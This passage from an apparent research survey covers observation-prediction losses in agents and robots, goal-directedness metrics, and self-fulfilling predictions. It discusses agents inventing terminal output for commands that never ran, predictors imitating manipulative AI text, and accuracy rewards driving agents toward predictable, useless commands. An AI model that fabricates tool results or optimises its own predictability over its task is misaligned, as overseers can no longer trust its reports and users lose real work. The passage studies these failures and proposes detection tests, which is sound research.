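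It isn't clear whether an observation loss makes this more common. Action-only training normally teaches the end-of-turn token because it belongs to the agent's turn. A joint model learns the same token, and learns terminal output only at positions inside a tool's turn. With exact training, the two models would therefore end their turns equally often, as Yu's theorem implies. But a real network has limited capacity and shares its weights across positions, so learning to predict terminal output could make it more likely to write such output in its own turns, and could make the invented output more convincing. Learning how tool turns begin and end may also help the model keep them separate from its own.

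Some developers may include the marker that opens a tool's turn in the observation loss, which teaches the model to produce that marker after its own turn. This is harmless if generation always stops at the end-of-turn token, but if the software misses the stop, the joint model can readily continue with a convincing made-up screen. Formats that separate turns with ordinary words instead of special tokens are riskier, since an agent may write those words for other reasons.

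The ActObs and ECHO experiments mainly compare how often agents solve their tasks. This doesn't show how often agents invent observations, since an agent can invent a result and still succeed, or fail for other reasons. A direct test would take one model, train one version on both actions and observations and another on actions alone, run both on the same tasks, and count the turns that contain output from a command that never ran. Some tools in the test should fail silently, because an agent that receives an empty response has a reason to invent the missing output. Researchers should also repeat the count after reinforcement learning, which could reduce invention if invented output makes tasks fail, or encourage it if the final check relies on the agent's own report.

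Preventing the error is easier than predicting it. The software has a record of which tokens it inserted, so it can check every result the agent reports against a log of real tool calls. This works for any agent and doesn't require a model of the world.

### Checking a prediction against what arrives

A robot that predicts its observations can compare those predictions with what its cameras record next. *Is the Future Compatible?* (Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely predictions matched observations in Cosmos Policy and LingBot-VA, using the models' compressed representations of the images. The match was usually closer in successful attempts. A randomly chosen success had a better match than a randomly chosen failure about 77% of the time for Cosmos Policy and 88% for LingBot-VA. These figures overstate how well the match separates successes from failures, because they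 include only tasks on which successes matched better on average.

On some other tasks, the relationship between prediction accuracy and success reversed. A robot trying to turn on a tap might stall and fail while the model accurately predicted an almost motionless scene. Ruan and colleagues call this background collapse. Dividing the prediction error by the amount of motion, as Hansen and Wang did, might reduce the problem.

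A predicted future can be checked against reality only after the robot has moved. To choose an action beforehand, Ruan and colleagues sampled eight predicted futures, averaged them, and executed the action whose future was closest to the average. The success rate rose from 66.6% to 67.3% in simulated kitchens and from 90.2% to 93.0% on RoboTwin. Given the number of attempts, either gain could be due to chance. The method also can't catch a mistake that most of the samples share.

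*World-Coherent Decoding* (Zhang, Ito and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the mismatch to choose among candidate futures. The failure rate was 4.9% in the quarter of attempts with the smallest early mismatch and 21.2% in the quarter with the largest. During deployment, the system trains a small network to estimate each candidate's mismatch, and it combines that estimate with a measure of how directly the model arrived at the action. With a version of LingBot-VA that had seen few altered scenes in training, success in such scenes rose from 55.8% to 60.9%. Choosing among the candidates at random gave 53.5%, so extra samples alone did not help. With the fully trained version, the gain was less than one percentage point.

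Comparing predicted frames with camera images can also help determine when a robot should stop following a plan. Wang and colleagues trained Motus to plan 64 actions at a time and added a small verifier that runs during the movement. The verifier receives the predicted frames, the latest camera image, the remaining actions and the instruction. If the verifier's confidence falls below one half, the robot makes a new plan. Each check takes 0.015 seconds.

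On six real tasks, the robot succeeded 75.0% of the time with the verifier, 61.7% when it always executed all 64 actions, and 65.8% when it replanned after every 16. The verifier also halved the average completion time compared with replanning every 16 actions. The benefit was smaller in simulation, where the robot succeeded 88.2% of the time with the verifier and 87.4% when it executed all 64 actions.

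The predicted frames appear to matter for the verifier. On five difficult simulated tasks, the success rate was 76.4% with the complete verifier, 74.0% with no verifier, and 71.6% with a verifier trained without the predicted frames. Simple measures of the difference between predicted and real images also did worse than no check, because many visible differences don't affect the task. A language agent that treated every improbable token as a warning would have the same problem, since a commit hash is always improbable.

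Qin, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models*, detected errors better and then tried to repair them. Their verifier scored failed attempts on LIBERO higher than successful ones 99.2% of the time. At a threshold meant to raise false alarms in 5% of successes, it caught 97.1% of failures, while the best alternative caught 73.5%. These percentages are consistent with a test containing only 34 failures, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the exact figures.

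After an alarm, a vision-language model compares the predicted frame with the real one and writes a short instruction, such as "pick up the orange juice bottle". The robot often did not follow these instructions until Qin and colleagues amplified their influence on the predicted video. Even then, success rose only from 97.85% to 98.10% on LIBERO, or ten more successes in 4,000 attempts, and from 72.60% to 72.98% on LIBERO-Plus. The gains may be small partly because some alarms come too late. The detection score uses the highest alarm in the whole attempt, so it counts alarms that come after the robot can no longer complete the task.

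A model that predicts observations may also carry a record of its recent errors. Aadithiyan (2026), in *Reading the Room*, examined a small version of DreamerV3, a learned simulator that updates its memory at every step. A linear readout of that memory behaved much like a running count of recent surprises. When the readout was used to decide when to look at a real observation, it caught more of the surprising moments than a threshold on image error did in two of three control tasks. But a threshold on the model's current surprise did as well as the readout or better in two of the three. Attempts to use the readout to correct the model's predicted rewards failed.

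For robots, the evidence for detecting errors is stronger than the evidence for recovering from them. Acting on imagined futures has reduced performance only slightly on average, but a 54-point loss on one task is serious for anyone who needs that task done. A robot could avoid that loss by choosing its actions without an imagined future, as Fast-WAM does, and still generate one for the verifier to check.

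The predicted video would have to depend on the chosen actions. If the robot reached around the left side of a box while the video showed it going around the right, the verifier could interrupt a good movement. Generating the video would also take time. In Utility-WAM's base model, predicting a future raised the time per decision on RoboTwin from 280 to 529 milliseconds, although a robot that used the video only for checking could start moving before it was finished.

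## Whether predicting observations makes a policy more goal-directed

Training can reduce a model's prediction error by making its predictions more accurate. A policy could also reduce the error by acting to make its predictions come true. If an observation loss taught policies to do this, it would give them a goal that their demonstrators did not have.

### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define goal-directedness by how well we can predict a policy's actions if we assume that it pursues some utility. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). For a single decision, it is

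$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log \pi_\beta(a \mid h) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\right], \qquad \pi_\beta(a \mid h) \propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid h, a]}.$$

Here $\pi_\beta$ is a hypothetical policy that pursues the utility $U$, and $\beta$ sets how consistently it picks the better action. We find the $\beta$ that best predicts the real policy, then subtract the score of a uniform guess among the $|A|$ actions. A mouse that walks toward cheese 80% of the time and away from it otherwise scores 0.19. A mouse that always walks toward it scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0, as does any policy that can't affect the outcome.

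The earlier players at the door show what the measure picks up. These are the scores when the utility is 1 for an open door and 0 for a shut one:

| Policy | Player goes left 70% | Player goes left 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning, or joint model that samples futures | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Joint model that takes the likeliest future | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Reinforcement learner with a reward for opening the door | 0.69 | 0.69 |

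MEG depends only on what a policy does, so policies that behave the same get the same score. If Yu's theorem holds exactly, an observation loss can't make an imitator more goal-directed by this measure. The decoding rule can make it more goal-directed, as the second row shows. The policy in that row mostly keeps the door shut with the second player, but it still gets a high score because MEG counts consistently avoiding an outcome as much as consistently pursuing one.

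The score also depends on which outcomes we consider and how difficult the task is. Every policy that never randomizes gets the maximum score for the goal of producing its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that we would learn little from measuring a language model against the text it writes. When they enlarged the goal region in a small grid world, the best policy's score fell, because more policies could reach the goal and success was weaker evidence of pursuing it.

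A policy can also fail at a task because it lacks the skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure how much of its ability a model uses:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual score} - \text{random score}}{\text{score with full use of its abilities} - \text{random score}}.$$

They estimated the abilities from subtasks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of each block's height. Most of the models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took too few measurements. Encouraging the models in the prompt helped only a little.

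Suppose random actions never succeed, an action-only agent completes 30% of its tasks when its skills would allow 60%, and a joint agent completes 45% when its skills would allow 90%. The joint agent is more capable, but this ratio is 0.5 for both. Higher success rates for joint models in the experiments with observation losses are therefore not evidence of stronger goals.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse might be seeking this piece of cheese, any cheese or relief from hunger, and its score depends on which goal the researcher specifies. They conclude that such a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. This is a serious objection to calling a single policy goal-directed, but it matters less when comparing two matched policies on the same tasks, because the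 same arbitrary choices apply to both.

### Why a predictor might have no goals of its own

In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus argues that language models trained only to predict text are best understood as simulators. Such a model doesn't seem to pursue a goal across all its outputs, but a suitable prompt can make it simulate someone who does. In this way it resembles the laws of physics, which apply equally to a chess player and a falling rock.

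A blog post about the essay, *Janus Simulators*, contrasts a language model with a person who has to predict the text of an old manuscript. The person might phone a librarian at Oxford and ask for the text. A language model could probably explain how to make such a call, but it just predicts the text and doesn't act on the world to improve its predictions.

On this view, any goals in a joint model's behavior come from the demonstrators, and behavior cloning copies the same goals, which can be harmful. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that an exceptionally strong chess game almost certainly came from human players in 1990 but from a program by 2022. Similarly, a predictor asked for work better than people usually produce may predict what an AI would write. If that AI would have tried to manipulate its readers, the predicted text could manipulate them too, even though the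 predictor has no such aim.

### Predictions that help to make themselves true

The simulator argument is most convincing when the model's output can't affect what it has to predict. This holds for recordings but often not after deployment. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of predictions that change their own targets, cites evidence from resuscitation decisions. If doctors withhold treatment because a model predicts that a patient will die, the patient's death confirms the prediction. A prediction of survival might also have come true. When several predictions would each be accurate if someone acted on them, accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the model should make.

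A robot policy that imagines a future and then acts on it has a loop of this kind. With the first player, the joint model that samples futures imagines an open door 69% of the time, and the door matches the imagined future in

$$0.69 \times 0.84 + 0.31 \times 0.64 = 78\%$$

of games. If the model had ignored its imagined future when acting, the two would have matched in only 57%.

No part of the training rewarded the model for making these forecasts come true, though someone who could see them might conclude that it was working to fulfill them. If the utility is 1 when the door matches the forecast, the model's MEG is 0.31, well above its 0.08 for opening the door. The forecasts come true more often because the inverse model links them to actions. The model's "goal" in each game is a random draw from what happened to the demonstrator, and the model still goes left 70% of the time, exactly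 like the cloned policy, which makes no forecasts.

### Two ways to reduce prediction error

A policy that trains on its own attempts has more opportunity to make the world predictable. Whether training encourages this depends on a term in the gradient. Let $\ell_t$ be the loss on the observation that follows action $a_t$, and let $E(\theta)$ be the expected total when the model chooses the actions. Differentiating gives

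$$\nabla_\theta E = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \ell_t\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\sum_{s \ge t}\ell_s\Big].$$

The first term is supervised learning, which keeps the recorded actions fixed and improves the predictions of what followed them. The second term adjusts the probability of each action based on the prediction errors that come after it. Descending this gradient makes an action less likely if it tends to lead to observations that the model predicts badly.

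An ordinary observation loss on collected attempts produces only the first term, because the training code treats the actions as data. To get the second term, developers would have to reward the policy for accurate predictions.

Suppose an agent can run `echo ok`, which always prints "ok", or a test that prints "pass" or "fail" with equal odds. A perfectly calibrated model has an expected error of 0 bits on the first command and 1 bit on the second. If the agent runs the test with probability $p$ and `echo ok` otherwise, the model's expected error is $p$ bits.

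The supervised term is now zero on average because no change to the predictions would improve them, so an ordinary observation loss does not push the agent toward either command. The second term makes the agent less likely to run the test. Its derivative with respect to the log-odds of running the test is $p(1-p)$, or 0.25 at even odds, so one descent step of size 1 lowers $p$ from 50% to 44%. Further steps move $p$ toward zero, and the agent's MEG for predictable output rises from 0 to nearly its maximum of 0.69.

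Suppose the test also shows which of two repairs will work, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for a working repair. Running the test then raises the agent's expected reward from 0.5 to 1. If the agent also loses $c$ for each bit of prediction error, running the test is worthwhile only when $c$ is below 0.5. Above that, the best policy is to run `echo ok` and guess which repair will work. A reward for accuracy can create a new goal that can conflict with gathering information.

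Shrivastava and colleagues use only the first term in ECHO. In their experiments, the loss on terminal output leveled off at 0.05 to 0.10 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). They attribute this remaining loss to details that vary from run to run, such as file names and byte counts. ECHO does not reward the agent for avoiding commands that produce such output.

That makes it puzzling that some of their runs collapsed into easily predicted output when the observation loss had a high weight. This probably happened because both losses update the same parameters. A large update meant to improve predictions can also change the action probabilities, and the reward may be too rare to correct the change. Once the agent repeats a useless command, its output is easy to predict, so the observation loss does little to stop the repetition. Researchers could test this explanation by checking whether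 observation updates favor commands with predictable output over equally common commands with variable output. If they do, this side effect works much like the missing second term.

There is less evidence about rewarding accuracy directly. The earlier Sokoban experiments included such a reward, but their results don't show whether the agents began to prefer predictable states.

Gradient updates act within a single training run, but a model's outputs can also end up in the training data for the next one. *Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs* gives the example of a language model that produces an excellent explanation of a formula. People learn the explanation and repeat it in papers and blogs, so the next model trains on it, which reinforces the computation that produced it. This can happen with purely supervised training and, according to the essay, doesn't require the model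 to want anything.

People's choices do most of the work in that example. If a policy trains on all of its own actions without any selection, the average push on its action probabilities is zero, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)\right] = 0.$$

If people retrain a policy on only the outputs they keep, it produces more outputs like those. Developers who discard confusing or unpredictable attempts before retraining could therefore select for predictable behavior without rewarding it.

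### When predictions serve as preferences

In active inference, a theory of behavior from neuroscience, acting to fulfill predictions is the whole point. The agent has a distribution $\tilde p(o)$ over the observations it "expects" in the sense of preferring them, much as a body expects to stay at 37°C. A simple version of the theory scores each action by how far its likely results depart from that distribution:

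$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(o \mid do(a))\,\|\,\tilde p(o)\big).$$

If the agent at the door prefers it open with probability 0.99, going left scores 0.2 bits and going right scores 4.6 bits. Lower scores are better, so the agent goes left.

This agent needs two distributions. One predicts the effects of each action and must be accurate. The other describes the outcomes the agent tries to bring about, and its designer can make it as unrealistic as they like. An observation loss trains only the first. If a system also used its forecasts as preferences, it would try to recreate whatever was common in its recordings. The joint model that picks the most likely future does roughly this.

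Critics of active inference have long objected that an agent that only avoids surprise would sit in a dark room, which is much like running `echo ok` forever. Defenders reply that a dark room would surprise an agent that expects food and company, and that fuller versions of the theory also favor actions that reduce uncertainty. An accuracy reward includes neither those expectations nor that preference for reducing uncertainty. Douglas and colleagues note that, in Markov decision processes, active inference can be seen as equivalent to control as inference, which derives a policy by conditioning a generative model on a goal. Among the systems discussed here, active inference is therefore most similar to policies that condition on success or a high return, where the user supplies the goal.

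### Competent agents already contain a predictive model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve enough different goals must have learned to predict its environment, however it was trained. This result goes from goals to prediction, whereas the question so far has been whether prediction leads to goals. Richens and colleagues use "world model" narrowly, to mean an approximation of the probability $P$ that a given action leads from one state to another. The term has many other uses, including for video generators and learned simulators (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026).

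Their agent receives a goal made up of as many as $n$ steps. It always succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible policy would. From its choices alone, an observer can then estimate every transition probability with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the door resets after each attempt, and the agent must commit to one of two goals, either that going left will open it more than $k$ times in ten or that it will do so at most $k$ times. An ideal agent takes the first bet for $k$ up to 8 and the second from 9 onward. We can infer from this switch that the probability is close to 0.9 without asking the agent for a prediction. For $P = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error bound is 0.14 at $n = 11$ and 0.045 at $n = 101$.

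Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The estimates improved as the agent learned to achieve longer goals, even though it failed some goals completely. However, they prove that when an agent pursues only immediate results, even an optimal policy need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

The original theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state and never randomizes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions for agents that achieve more than half of the best possible success rate, but the goals must still refer to the true state of the world. If they refer only to observations, an agent can be optimal without knowing how the world works, for example when every state looks the same. This limits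 what the theorem implies for a robot with a camera or an agent that sees only a terminal's output.

The result implies that even without an observation loss, a policy trained by behavior cloning or reinforcement learning must contain a world model if it is competent at enough long goals. The theorem doesn't apply to the cloned door player, because that policy takes no instructions and achieves only 39% of the possible success rate at keeping the door shut. Nor does it apply to the terminal agents, which fail most difficult tasks, so it is consistent with ordinary GRPO barely improving their predictions of terminal output. The theorem also concerns what can be inferred from an agent's choices, and an agent might choose well without being able to write out an accurate forecast.

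Richens and colleagues say their proof shows that the policy contains a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The proof also doesn't show that predictors become agents. An accurate model could help a policy pursue any goal, so we can't infer from its presence which goal, if any, the policy pursues.

### What a direct comparison would need

No published study appears to measure goal-directedness in matched joint and action-only policies. Everitt and colleagues compared released language models, which differ in much more than their losses.

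*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen et al., 2026) studied one model, GPT-OSS-20B, moving through text grids toward a target. The researchers could recover a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity, and its actions were broadly consistent with that map. But in grids with a key and no door, where the key had no use, the model picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went toward it. It may have learned from its training text that keys usually matter. Judging the moves only against the official target would have counted them as mistakes and missed the pattern.

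A suitable experiment would train copies of one language model with and without an observation loss, then give each version reinforcement learning with and without a reward for accurate predictions. Researchers could offer each agent two equally useful commands, one with more predictable output, then make the less predictable command more useful. They would also need to measure each agent's skills separately, as Everitt and colleagues do. If only the agents rewarded for accuracy still choose the predictable command when it is less useful, the second term in the gradient is responsible. If agents with an observation loss but no accuracy reward also do this, the loss's side effects on the shared weights are strong enough to act like a goal.
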